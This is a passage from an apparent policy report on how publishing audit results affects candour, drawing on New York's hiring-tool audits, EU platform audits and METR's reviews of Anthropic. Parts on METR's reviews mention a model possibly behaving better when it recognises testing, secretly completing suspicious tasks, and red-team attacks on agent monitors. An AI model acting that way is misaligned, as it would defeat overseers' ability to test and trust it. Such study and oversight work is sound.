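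The 2015 Act's own protections have been unreliable since they expired on 30 September 2025, because Congress has alternated between short renewals and lapses. A stopgap funding bill in September 2026 extended them to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). The House version of the annual defence bill would renew the Act for ten years, but the Senate version would not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, won't support a long renewal without a provision on free speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*). Starks explains that Paul's complaint is about past practices at the federal cybersecurity agency, so the stalemate is little evidence of whether the protections work.

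Researchers could use the lapses to help answer that question by comparing how much information companies shared just before, during and just after each one. A small drop would be hard to interpret, because companies may have expected Congress to restore the protections soon. A large drop would be good evidence that companies share less when they lose legal protection, even when nobody plans to publish what they say.

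## Published AI audits under New York City and EU law

New York City requires employers that use certain hiring software to publish the results of independent audits, and the European Union requires the same of the largest online platforms. New York's rule took effect in July 2023, and the first EU reports came out at the end of 2024. By contrast, a company that hires a security tester can usually expect the report to stay private.

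Both laws required publication from the start, so they offer no before-and-after comparison like the one at the Federal Open Market Committee. They do show how companies behave when publication is compulsory. A company that objects to publication can tell its auditor less, avoid having an audit, or keep a bad result off its website. Only the first is a loss of candour. Outsiders can easily confuse the three, because each leaves less for the public to read, but they need different remedies.

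### What New York employers must post

New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated employment decision tools, such as software that scores job applicants or decides which ones move forward. An employer may use one only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also notify candidates and post a summary of the audit in the employment section of its website.

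The audit consists mostly of calculating impact ratios. For each race and sex group, the auditor calculates the share of applicants whom the tool selected, or scored above the median, and divides it by the highest share of any group. Suppose a tool advances 60 of 200 men (30 percent) and 21 of 100 women (21 percent). The women's impact ratio is 0.7. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so the employer can post the 0.7 ratio and keep using the tool.

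An auditor could produce all of this without speaking to anyone who chose or uses the tool. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the law does not specify how the auditor gets access to the tool or what evidence to collect. The audit can also leave out some data, such as particular time periods, if it discloses this.

In practice, the employer decides whether New York City's law applies to its tool. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion. Under the city's rules, this roughly means that the tool's output counts for more than any other factor or can overrule a person's conclusion. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one consideration among several can decide that it needs no audit, and it doesn't have to disclose that decision.

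### Employers that posted nothing

In *Null Compliance* (2024), an early study of New York City's law, Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers. They found only 13 distinct audit reports and 13 of the required notices, according to *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025). Wright and colleagues called the pattern "null compliance" because a missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. The employer may have decided, perhaps correctly, that the law didn't cover its software.

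Gerchick and colleagues then spent hundreds of hours searching for audits. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports covering 116 audits, posted by 31 organisations, some of which sold hiring tools. They found audits for about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. According to an industry report, more than 98 percent of those companies use software to track applicants. Some of that software doesn't rank or reject anyone, so 98 percent is too high a benchmark, but the right one is very likely far above 2 percent.

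The city did little to find out which employers were breaking the law. In a December 2025 review, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli called the city's enforcement "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. His staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, whereas the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The department had particular trouble with employers that posted no audit and didn't disclose that they used AI, because it had nothing to check.

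The requirement to publish audit results probably discouraged some employers from getting audits, because a low impact ratio could help a rejected applicant sue. But audits also cost money, the law's definition made it easy for employers to decide they weren't covered, and when Gerchick and colleagues wrote their paper, they knew of no case in which the city had enforced the law. Employers might have avoided audits for those reasons even if the results had stayed private.

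Evidence from the next year or two may help separate these explanations. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a blog post by Timko and Schmidt from a firm that carries out these audits, reports that the city has promised to adopt most of DiNapoli's recommendations. In January 2026, DLA Piper's lawyers also warned employers to prepare for stricter enforcement. If enforcement becomes stricter and many more audits appear while the publication rule stays the same, then employers were avoiding audits mainly because the law was weakly enforced.

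### Bad results and missing data

Some employers published unflattering results. Gerchick and colleagues found that 53 percent of the 116 audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier study, which found that 96 percent of individual ratios were above 0.8. That study's 13 reports contained 386 ratios, or about 30 each, so the remaining 4 percent amounts to slightly more than one low ratio per report on average.

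Nobody can count the audits that employers commissioned and never posted. An employer whose audit shows an impact ratio of 0.5 could stop using the tool, which is what the city would want, or keep using it and decide that the law never applied. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports from 2023 but 2024 successors for only 13 of them, and any of these explanations could account for the other 12. Some employers or auditors replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address, and one report disappeared while the researchers were still checking their data. One auditor gave tools a verdict of "passed" on various standards, and the researchers never found a published report in which that auditor had failed a tool. Every tool may have deserved to pass, or clients whose tools failed may not have published their reports.

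An employer can also meet the law while revealing very little about its own hiring, because auditors may pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose a tool advances 30 percent of men and 18 percent of women at one employer, a ratio of 0.6. At nine other employers of the same size, it advances 30 percent of men and 27 percent of women. If the auditor pools the data from all ten, the ratio is 0.87, and every one of them can post that number. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in reports posted by different companies, including JetBlue and Pfizer, and usually couldn't tell how much of an employer's own data an audit contained.

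Auditors may use "test data" if there isn't enough real data, and they did so in about 16 percent of the reports. In at least one of those, the auditor had generated applicants' scores at random.

There is less evidence about what employers told their auditors. In *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) studied the experiences of firms that offer these audits. According to Gerchick and colleagues' summary, auditors had difficulty getting the data they needed and worried that the law was vague enough to let dishonest companies choose favourable data. Auditors may have lacked data because employers withheld it, because the software vendor held it instead of the employer that needed the audit, or because many applicants don't state their race or sex. In 83 percent of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing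 for far more applicants than it was available for. Under the extreme assumption that all the applicants with missing data in an audit belonged to whichever group would look worst, 70 percent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. The share falls to 28 percent if those applicants resemble the rest.

The New York law is good evidence that companies will avoid an audit when the rules let them. It is weak evidence that publication makes them less candid during an audit, because an auditor who needs only a table of applicants and scores doesn't depend much on candour.

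### How the EU audits work

The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on illegal content and other online harms, is much harder for companies to avoid. The European Commission designates each platform or search engine with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 37, the company must then pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audit checks whether the company complies with the Act, including its duty to assess and reduce "systemic risks" such as harm to children or the spread of illegal content.

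Article 37 also requires companies to give the auditor all relevant data and access to their premises, to answer oral or written questions, and not to hamper or unduly influence the audit. Illinois's law doesn't mention questions or interference. If the auditor can't examine something or reach a conclusion, the report has to explain why. The Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover for breaching the Act, which is a much bigger threat than a $1 million fine in Illinois.

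For each requirement, the auditor gives a conclusion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. A company with a bad result gets recommendations and must explain in a second report how it will carry them out or why it won't.

Article 42 requires the company to publish both reports within three months of receiving the audit. It can remove confidential information and anything that could make its service less secure, undermine public security or harm users. "Confidential information" could cover more than the trade secrets that a developer may remove in Illinois. But the company must send the complete reports to the Commission and its national regulator, with its reasons for each deletion, so officials can check whether it removed too much.

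### What the platforms' reports contained

Some companies had yet to publish their reports for the latest round by 1 December, according to Scott and Jahangir's *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (2026). The latest complete figures therefore come from KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), which compares the first two rounds. KPMG also carries out these audits, so it has some interest in making them look good.

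| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 19 | 23 |
| Reports with a negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |
| Requirements: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Requirements: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Requirements: negative | 11% | 6% |

The overall opinion is usually negative because a single breach is enough for a negative opinion. This may make platforms slightly more candid, since a platform that already expects to fail has less to lose by admitting another problem. Illinois auditors will instead say whether a developer has "substantially complied". Most developers may pass, which would make a failure more conspicuous and give developers more reason to hide problems.

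KPMG describes the fall in negative conclusions as a steady improvement. Platforms may well have fixed problems, but auditors could also have become more lenient, or learned less. The percentages for individual requirements apparently leave out those on which the auditor reached no conclusion, since they add up to 100 without a category for them. If an auditor gave a negative conclusion one year and no conclusion the next, the figures would look better even if the platform had changed nothing.

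Results can also change sharply for reasons that have little to do with candour. Wikipedia had the same auditor in both rounds, but went from no negative conclusions in the first to the highest share of any service in the second. KPMG's count probably exaggerates the change, because the auditor gave one conclusion for each article of the Act and KPMG counted it once for every requirement in that article.

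By December 2025, KPMG had found no published report from Temu, a shopping site, or XNXX, a pornography site. They may have been late or may not have completed an audit. The Commission had designated both in mid-2024, so the law clearly applied to them, whereas it is uncertain whether New York's law applied to the employers there.

Deletions from the published reports seem to have been a smaller problem than many people might expect. In the opening sections and summary of X's first report, the visible deletions are names and contact details, and dozens of criticisms remain. Other companies may have removed more; Google (2025), for example, labelled its published response to its auditor a "Non-Confidential Version". But academic critics of the reports have complained much more about what auditors never examined than about what companies deleted.

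### Auditors that declined to conclude

In the first round of DSA audits, auditors gave no conclusion on many of the most important requirements. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) reports that Ernst & Young (EY) gave no conclusion on 14 of them for Facebook, and KPMG gave none on six for TikTok. In each case, the Commission was already investigating the company. The auditors argued that the Commission might have evidence they hadn't seen, so they couldn't be sure enough to give an opinion.

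Holznagel finds no basis for this in the Act. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, thinks the auditors also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them. Their industry group had advised members to withhold conclusions in many such cases.

These gaps are not evidence that the platforms withheld anything. EY wrote that Facebook "cooperated fully" with its requests about the investigations. But the gaps weaken an argument from financial auditing, which holds that managers stay candid because the auditor can refuse to give an opinion. That threat deters secrecy only if readers take a refusal as a sign that the company hid something. When auditors refuse because of an investigation and also praise the company's cooperation, a company that has been secretive can escape suspicion.

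The gaps also occur where candour would be hardest, because a platform under investigation has the most reason to be careful about what it tells an auditor whose complete report goes to the investigator. In November 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok had not properly assessed how its video feed can lead users into harmful "rabbit holes" (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). The finding concerns the same risk assessment rules that KPMG had skipped in TikTok's first audit. A full audit might have revealed the problem two years earlier, or TikTok might have told the auditor nothing useful.

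Even where auditors reached conclusions, many asked questions that a company could answer without revealing much. Holznagel found that they mostly checked whether a platform had a process for assessing risks, and rarely whether its assessment was right. EY's contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, excluded legal interpretations, so EY relied on Meta's definitions where the Act was vague. For example, the Act requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post obviously illegal content, and the report shows that Facebook's threshold is seven violations in a year. Publication did some good here, because outsiders can now debate whether seven is too many. But because the auditors asked for so little, their lack of complaints is weak evidence that companies were open with them.

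### X and its two auditors

The best evidence about access comes from the social network X. Its first auditor, FTI Consulting, ignored the industry group's advice and gave conclusions, some of them negative, on matters that the Commission was investigating. The resulting report, *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), says that FTI's need for information that X considered commercially or legally privileged "reduced evidence collection in some areas".

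FTI also couldn't get enough evidence to judge whether X dealt with reports of illegal content promptly and fairly. According to Albert, X claimed to have a separate assessment of risks related to its use of data but didn't give it to the auditor. X may have been concealing the assessment, or it may never have written one.

The report doesn't say why X claimed privilege. X may have been worried about publication, but fear of the regulator seems at least as likely, because the Commission had opened its investigation of X three months before the audit began and would get the complete report whether or not X published it. The rule that companies must provide all relevant data evidently didn't stop X from claiming privilege. The same could happen in Illinois, where developers' lawyers are already thinking about privilege.

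Publication led one auditor, FTI, to leave documents out of its report. The Act requires an auditor to document its qualifications, but FTI declined to attach the documents to a report with "potential for unlimited distribution" and offered to share them privately on request. The omission is minor, but its cause is clear because FTI stated it.

FTI wrote in the same report that X's compliance staff had had difficulty asserting their authority inside the company. An auditor would probably learn that by talking to employees, so at least some of them may have been fairly open even though the report would be public.

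X rejected FTI's recommendations on systemic risks, citing the Commission's investigation. It then replaced FTI with BDO, which belonged to the industry group. In X's second report, BDO gave no conclusion on the matters under investigation, and all its conclusions on individual requirements were positive, some with comments. Albert points out that the Act doesn't require a company to keep the same auditor, and that some other EU rules require periodic changes. But only one other company, the shopping site AliExpress, changed auditors between the first two rounds.

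X may not have needed to tell BDO any less than it told FTI, because it could expect BDO to publish less. An AI developer in Illinois will also choose its own auditor, so it could switch auditors after a harsh first report. Publication gives it more reason to switch but also makes the switch public. Pornhub, unlike X, kept FTI, which in 2026 found it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, Scott and Jahangir report. Pornhub still refuses to introduce the age checks that EU officials want, so a company that keeps a critical auditor won't necessarily act on the criticism.

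### Why frontier developers are different

Avoidance should be much less of a problem for frontier AI audits than it was in New York, because the Illinois law applies to a handful of famous companies and anyone can check whether each has posted a report. But a developer could still do something similar to the New York employers who decided that the law didn't cover their tools, by defining a dangerous capability so narrowly in its safety framework that a worrying model falls outside the definition.

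Candour matters more in audits of frontier developers than in audits of employers or social networks. An auditor with complete applicant data can calculate an impact ratio even if the employer would prefer otherwise. An auditor can also test much of a platform by opening an account. X told FTI that its form for reporting illegal content was available only within the EU, but FTI tested the form and found that people could use it worldwide. The wider availability wasn't a breach, but the test easily corrected X's mistake about its own service. Opening an account wouldn't show an auditor whether a developer reran a dangerous-capability test, or how it uses an unreleased model internally.

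Even if publication has only a small effect on candour under these two laws, it could have a larger effect on candour in frontier audits. The EU reports are at least closer to the Illinois ones than New York City's are, because EU auditors examine how a company assesses its own risks and must describe its failures publicly.

A frontier developer, OpenAI, will soon be audited under EU law. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, so its search function will need annual audits. The first group of platforms published their audits about 19 months after designation. On that timetable, the first ChatGPT report would appear in early 2028, as the Illinois audits begin. The European Commission would receive the complete report from OpenAI's EU auditor, while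 Illinois officials would receive only a redacted report from its Illinois auditor. The audits will cover different subjects, so a comparison would be rough, but if both auditors describe how they got their evidence, readers could see whether OpenAI was more guarded with one than with the other.

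## Outside reviews of frontier AI developers so far

Frontier developers let outsiders test their models and, in a few cases, read their private safety evidence. These reviews are mostly voluntary, so the developer and the reviewer negotiate what the reviewer sees and what it may publish. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of advanced AI agents, has written some of the most detailed public accounts. It published several reviews of Anthropic's safety evidence between October 2025 and November 2026.

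*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) distinguishes between checking whether a developer follows its framework and judging whether the framework is good enough. Illinois auditors will do the first. METR's reviews are closer to the second, because they assess whether Anthropic's evidence supports its claim that the risk is low. A critical METR review is embarrassing, but it doesn't accuse Anthropic of breaking a rule. An Illinois audit could, so developers will have more reason to be guarded with Illinois auditors.

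### Who decides what a reviewer may publish

OpenAI published extracts from its contracts with outside testers in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Testers sign a confidentiality agreement. One extract lets them publish non-commercial research only if they leave out confidential information and OpenAI approves the text in writing. Confidential information includes unreleased models and all their outputs. Another extract also treats the tester's own work and the contract's terms as confidential. A third, looser extract lets researchers publish non-commercial work on models that are already public, and ends confidentiality after two years for anything that isn't a trade secret.

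OpenAI writes that it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the approval clause doesn't limit it to those grounds. If OpenAI refused to approve a report, the tester might not be free to explain why, or even to describe the clause. METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular have all published reports on OpenAI's models after this kind of review. Those reports show that OpenAI does give approval, but not what it turned down or how much the testers softened their findings before seeking approval.

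Other developers disclose less about who tests their models. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), one company said it used outside organisations but preferred not to identify them. OpenAI named the US and UK government AI institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, and said it reports testers' findings "where possible and relevant" in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. So even when a government institute tests a model, the public may get the developer's summary of the results.

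Evaluators have begun to write shared standards, including AEF-1, to which METR contributed, according to its *Careers* page. But Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that standards for how companies work with outside assessors are still in their infancy. They add that the public rarely sees the contracts between the two, and that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses private information.

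Developers also have security reasons for secrecy. A reviewer can be hacked, so a developer worried about theft might withhold information even from a reviewer that publishes nothing. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. METR (2026) sorts what it knows into six levels of confidentiality, and staff who work on an unreleased model refer to it only by a codename. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its public systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive (METR's *Updates*).

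### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The first review covered *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which assesses the risk that Anthropic's models might take harmful actions on their own. Anthropic wrote the report as practice for duties that its safety framework might later impose (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). METR (2025) read the unredacted report and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, received written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees.

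METR published several more reviews of Anthropic in 2026. The three below differ in how much METR saw and how much it could publish.

| Review | What METR saw | What stayed private | Anthropic's power over METR's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026, sabotage risk | The unredacted report, a draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Five passages of Anthropic's report; METR reworded one minor point | Redaction and a general veto |
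| May 2026, risks from automated research | A private supplement, the questions in a staff survey, summaries of follow-up conversations | The underlying evidence; Anthropic redacted nothing from METR's review | Redaction and a general veto |
| November 2026, speed of AI research | A private version of Anthropic's risk report and extensive other data | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | Redaction of any non-public information |

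METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's risk assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, a model it had released weeks earlier. METR agreed that the risk of the model's own misbehaviour contributing to a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". It disagreed with some of the reasoning, mainly because the model might recognise when it was being tested and behave better.

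METR also judged Anthropic's redactions. It thought publishing the five passages would do Anthropic some harm and tell the public little about the risk, although part of one passage could safely have been published. Anthropic had removed four of the passages to protect intellectual property, but METR noted that one of the four contained none and was only commercially sensitive, which would not justify a redaction in Illinois. The Illinois Act doesn't require auditors to comment on redactions. It probably should, because officials there will see only the redacted copy, and the auditor is the only outsider who will know what is missing.

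Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. But it let METR say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it was never published. METR was also free to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything. The only change was that METR reworded a minor point about how the model's training differed from its predecessor's, so that it revealed less.

After seeing a draft of METR's review, Anthropic revised its own report, and METR wrote a second version of the review that dropped two significant criticisms and six minor ones. METR (2026) published both versions and recommended that people read the first. Anthropic got credit for its improvements, but the criticisms that had prompted them stayed public.

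METR was harsher in May, in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which assessed Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of outside evidence, such as months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of science. It called Anthropic's own evidence inadequate and said so in the summary on its website (METR, 2026).

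Anthropic therefore twice allowed the publication of a critical review that it could have blocked. That is encouraging, but in both cases the reviewer agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. We don't know how a developer would use a veto if a reviewer concluded that its model was dangerous. METR wants future agreements to cover only redactions.

### What Anthropic told METR in private

Both reviews include awkward facts that Anthropic shared in private correspondence. These disclosures are about the closest available thing to direct evidence about candour in a frontier AI review.

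One of METR's criticisms concerned the tasks on which Anthropic trains its models. Anthropic told METR that its scan for rewards that might encourage a model to seek power had failed to run on 4 percent of these tasks. It also said that a basic check by humans suggested the unscanned tasks were no more worrying than the others. Because of these and other new details, METR downgraded its criticism from significant to minor.

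Another disclosure had mixed results. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at secretly completing a suspicious task during normal work. It then told METR that the experiments behind this finding had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than the published results implied. METR became slightly less worried about the model but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments, and it published both reactions.

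The third disclosure led directly to a published criticism. Anthropic's staff survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Five of the 16 participants initially answered something other than "unlikely". Anthropic followed up with them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. In correspondence, it told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. In its published review, METR called this a significant problem with how Anthropic had presented its evidence. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report, and removed the criticism from its updated review.

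In all three cases, Anthropic told METR something unflattering when it had good reason to expect a published review. METR doesn't say whether Anthropic volunteered each point or was answering a question. The stakes were also low, because a miscounted survey response is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit and Anthropic could have used its veto if METR had written something it couldn't accept.

Employees may also not have been fully candid with their own company in the survey. METR thought the follow-ups could have biased the results, since people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. It had no reason to think the pressure was strong in this case, but it had read only Anthropic's summaries of those exchanges. Anthropic also told staff in the survey's title and opening line that their answers would help decide whether the model had reached a higher risk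 level. If employees did give overly reassuring answers, they did so before METR was involved, so keeping METR's review private would not have prevented it.

An auditor could get around this by speaking to the five employees alone. In describing how it carried out the March and May reviews, METR mentions a shared Slack channel and, for the March review, comments on a draft, but no interviews like those in the pilot.

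### More access and more redaction

The November review covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, a more commercially sensitive subject. METR wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence behind them. Anthropic's stated purpose was to withhold confidential details that might help rival developers move faster.

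METR had the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any finding depended heavily on it. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Even this was difficult, because describing some redactions clearly risked revealing the redacted information.

Readers therefore know METR's verdict and roughly how much of the evidence behind it they can't see. That is much better than an unexplained gap, but they lose more than they would if the hidden evidence were straightforward, because other experts might have interpreted it differently. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were quite uncertain about it.

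METR agreed in a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low. But it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The public and private versions of Anthropic's August report seem to have differed in tone on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI had sped up its research considerably, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have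 been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's public sentence wasn't false, and its own best guess supported it. But Anthropic gave the public a firmer statement than it gave METR, on a question where the uncertainty was the important part. Brinsa is a commentator who wants to make a point about secrecy, but readers can judge the quotations without relying on Brinsa's interpretation. The quotations suggest that Anthropic was more candid with METR than with the public, which is what we would expect if publicity affects published text more than the private conversation behind it. Auditors of company accounts seem to have behaved similarly when they discussed dozens of difficult matters with clients and published one or two.

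Between March and November, Anthropic gave METR more access and removed more from what METR published. Developers may be willing to show reviewers sensitive evidence only if they can keep it out of the published report. But the subject of the reviews had also changed, and Anthropic had had a year to learn to trust METR, so these reviews can't show that the redaction rights led Anthropic to grant more access.

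An Illinois developer could probably make many of the same deletions, since information that would help a rival build better models is often a trade secret. A finding that the developer had crossed its own warning threshold would be much harder to delete as a trade secret.

### How much outsiders should be able to read

Brundage and colleagues propose giving the auditor's full report to the board, the executives and, in some cases, regulators, and a summary or redacted version to everyone else. They want auditors to have access to staff interviews and governance records as well as models, and they want companies to be able to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions.

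They also define four levels of assurance, ranging from the lowest, where the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, to the highest, where the auditor can rule out serious deception by the company. They regard the lowest level as the best of current practice, and the top two aren't feasible yet. Frontier audits will therefore have to rely on the company's candour for the next few years.

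Homewood and colleagues set out three approaches to disclosure for a voluntary review.

| Approach | What the public gets | What key stakeholders get privately |
|---|---|---|
| Minimalist | Acknowledgement that a review took place | Nothing further |
| More ambitious | The overall result | A summary report |
| Comprehensive | The summary report | Detailed results |

Illinois will go further than the most comprehensive of these, because it requires the auditor's own report as well as a summary. But it gives regulators only the redacted copy, while Brundage and colleagues would give them more in some cases. Both papers have authors at METR, and *Frontier AI Auditing* also has authors at Apollo Research. These organisations know better than most what access is realistic, but they also depend on developers for that access, so they may tend to propose terms that developers will accept.

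The Canadian AI Safety Institute argues that evaluators should be as transparent as possible, except about details that could help someone misuse a model or spoil a future test, according to a summary by its counterpart, the UK AISI. Examples include data on chemical or biological weapons and ways to get around a model's safeguards. The proposal is about how evaluators explain their tests, and publishing a test method doesn't embarrass any particular person, so it fits a test result better than an engineer's account of why the team released a model early.

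A developer's public summary could still mislead people under any of these arrangements. As a simple remedy, the auditor could sign a statement that the summary fairly reflects the full report.

### Why employees might hold back

Homewood and colleagues list self-censorship by employees as a significant limit on outside reviews, and they group its causes into three kinds.

The psychological causes of employees' silence are fear of retaliation by managers or colleagues and the belief that speaking up won't change anything. The organisational causes involve money and loyalty: employees may want to protect a high salary, and a whole team may keep quiet when everyone gains from a release or a rise in the company's value. This shared incentive seems especially relevant to frontier developers, where staff who own shares could lose a great deal of money if the company failed an audit before a big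 launch.

The legal causes are the most relevant to publication. A review showing that a company knew about a possible harm and did too little about it could help someone prove negligence in court. Employees may also worry that talking to an outsider would breach their confidentiality agreements, even if the company hired that person.

The evidence Homewood and colleagues cite for these causes comes mostly from general research on auditing and workplace behaviour, including an experiment in which groups behaved dishonestly when they shared the rewards. This evidence suggests that self-censorship is likely at AI companies, but doesn't measure it. They also cite research suggesting that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they haven't raised with senior managers. An engineer whose manager has ignored a concern may be glad when an auditor asks about it.

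Most of these causes, like the fear of an angry manager, would exist even if nobody published the findings. Publication could weaken the belief that speaking up won't change anything, because a company is more likely to fix a problem that its customers can read about. Publication probably adds most to worries about lawsuits and about a bad report hurting the company's value.

The remedies that Homewood and colleagues suggest are also mostly compatible with publication. A developer could offer anonymous surveys and private interviews, protect whistleblowers, and tell staff in writing that their confidentiality agreements don't stop them from answering the auditor. Telling staff this takes little effort, so a developer's refusal would give the auditor reason for concern. Homewood and colleagues also suggest bonuses for complying with the framework and penalties for breaking it, but these might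 work less well, since an employee who would lose a bonus over a lapse has one more reason not to mention it.

Reviewers can also rely less on what people tell them by testing systems themselves. In March 2026 a METR employee finished three weeks of attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. In October METR published a similar exercise at OpenAI, carried out with someone from Redwood Research. METR reports that the testers found new vulnerabilities in both exercises. Like outside researchers who look for software flaws, they did not need anyone to admit to them. But this method works only for systems that a tester can attack, and it wouldn't reveal why someone ignored a warning.

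### What developers publish about themselves

Publicity does not always silence developers. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping to build biological weapons had been off for conversations with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* called this the most serious disclosure in the report, ahead of the company's decision to raise its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses several other admissions, including a case of unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources.

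Anthropic's report disclosed an eleven-month lapse in a safeguard, the kind of problem a company might be expected to hide. This is good evidence that publicity doesn't stop all serious disclosures. It is very weak evidence about how many disclosures publicity does stop, because we can't tell from one company's admissions what it left out. The lapse had also ended about four months before Anthropic published the report, so companies may be willing to publicise problems only once they have fixed them.

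Criticism that was due to be published also prompted some disclosure. After METR's draft review in February, Anthropic added material to its sabotage report that it had previously shared only in private, and METR dropped the corresponding criticism. Companies similarly expanded their financial disclosures when they knew what their auditors would discuss.

Developers hardly mention fear of lawsuits when writing about these reviews. OpenAI gives confidentiality, intellectual property and accuracy as its reasons for checking testers' publications. Anthropic says it makes redactions to protect intellectual property and public safety and to avoid helping rivals. These statements are weak evidence that lawsuits don't worry developers, because a company would be unlikely to announce that it had deleted a passage to keep it from plaintiffs. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body,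 writes that outside assessments can complement a company's internal safety processes but can't replace them, a view that would favour letting each company decide how much outside scrutiny it needs.

Individual complaints that companies have discouraged staff from publishing inconvenient safety research would be relevant here, but they are anecdotes. A company can decline to publish a paper because it is embarrassing, because it would help rivals or because it isn't very good, and outsiders can rarely tell which. It would be much more informative to know how many safety papers each company's staff submitted for approval, how many the company blocked, and why.

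All of the reviews described here also involved companies that agreed to take part. A developer that expects to look bad can decline, limit the scope or choose a reviewer with less expertise, and the public may never hear about it. Anthropic was therefore probably more open with METR than an average developer would be, and possibly more open than Anthropic itself would be with an auditor it could not refuse.

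METR says it has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It does not list Nvidia or xAI, which both signed the White House accord, though they may have worked with other reviewers. The audits promised under the accord should therefore include at least some companies with less experience of outside review, and those companies will find it harder to say no.

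## One finding under four publication rules

METR and Anthropic could negotiate what METR would publish, but under the Illinois law most of the terms will be fixed before an audit begins. A hypothetical example shows how different publication rules might change what a developer tells the auditor.

Suppose a developer's safety framework promises that no more than 50 employees will use a new model until the company has tested whether the model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. On 3 April 2028 the head of engineering lets 400 engineers use a new model to write code before the tests are finished. The testers finish on 24 April, and the results are reassuring. Only the head of engineering and four testers know about the three-week gap, and one of the testers objected to it in a phone call. An auditor begins work in September and delivers a report on 1 December.

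### What the auditor could find unaided

The auditor could find the gap by comparing the log of who used the model with the date on the final test report. But if the auditor asks only whether the company ran the promised tests, the company can truthfully say it did. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) point out in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that outside assurance mostly doesn't yet cover the risks of using a model internally before release, so auditors have had little practice at checking this.

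Brundage and colleagues suggest tracking how a company uses its computing power, which could reveal heavy use of a model that nobody had mentioned. They add that this is technically difficult, and that auditors will probably have to trust the company's figures in less thorough audits. State officials are unlikely to notice the omission either. Illinois developers must normally send them, every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the company could summarise the April results without mentioning that the engineers had started early.

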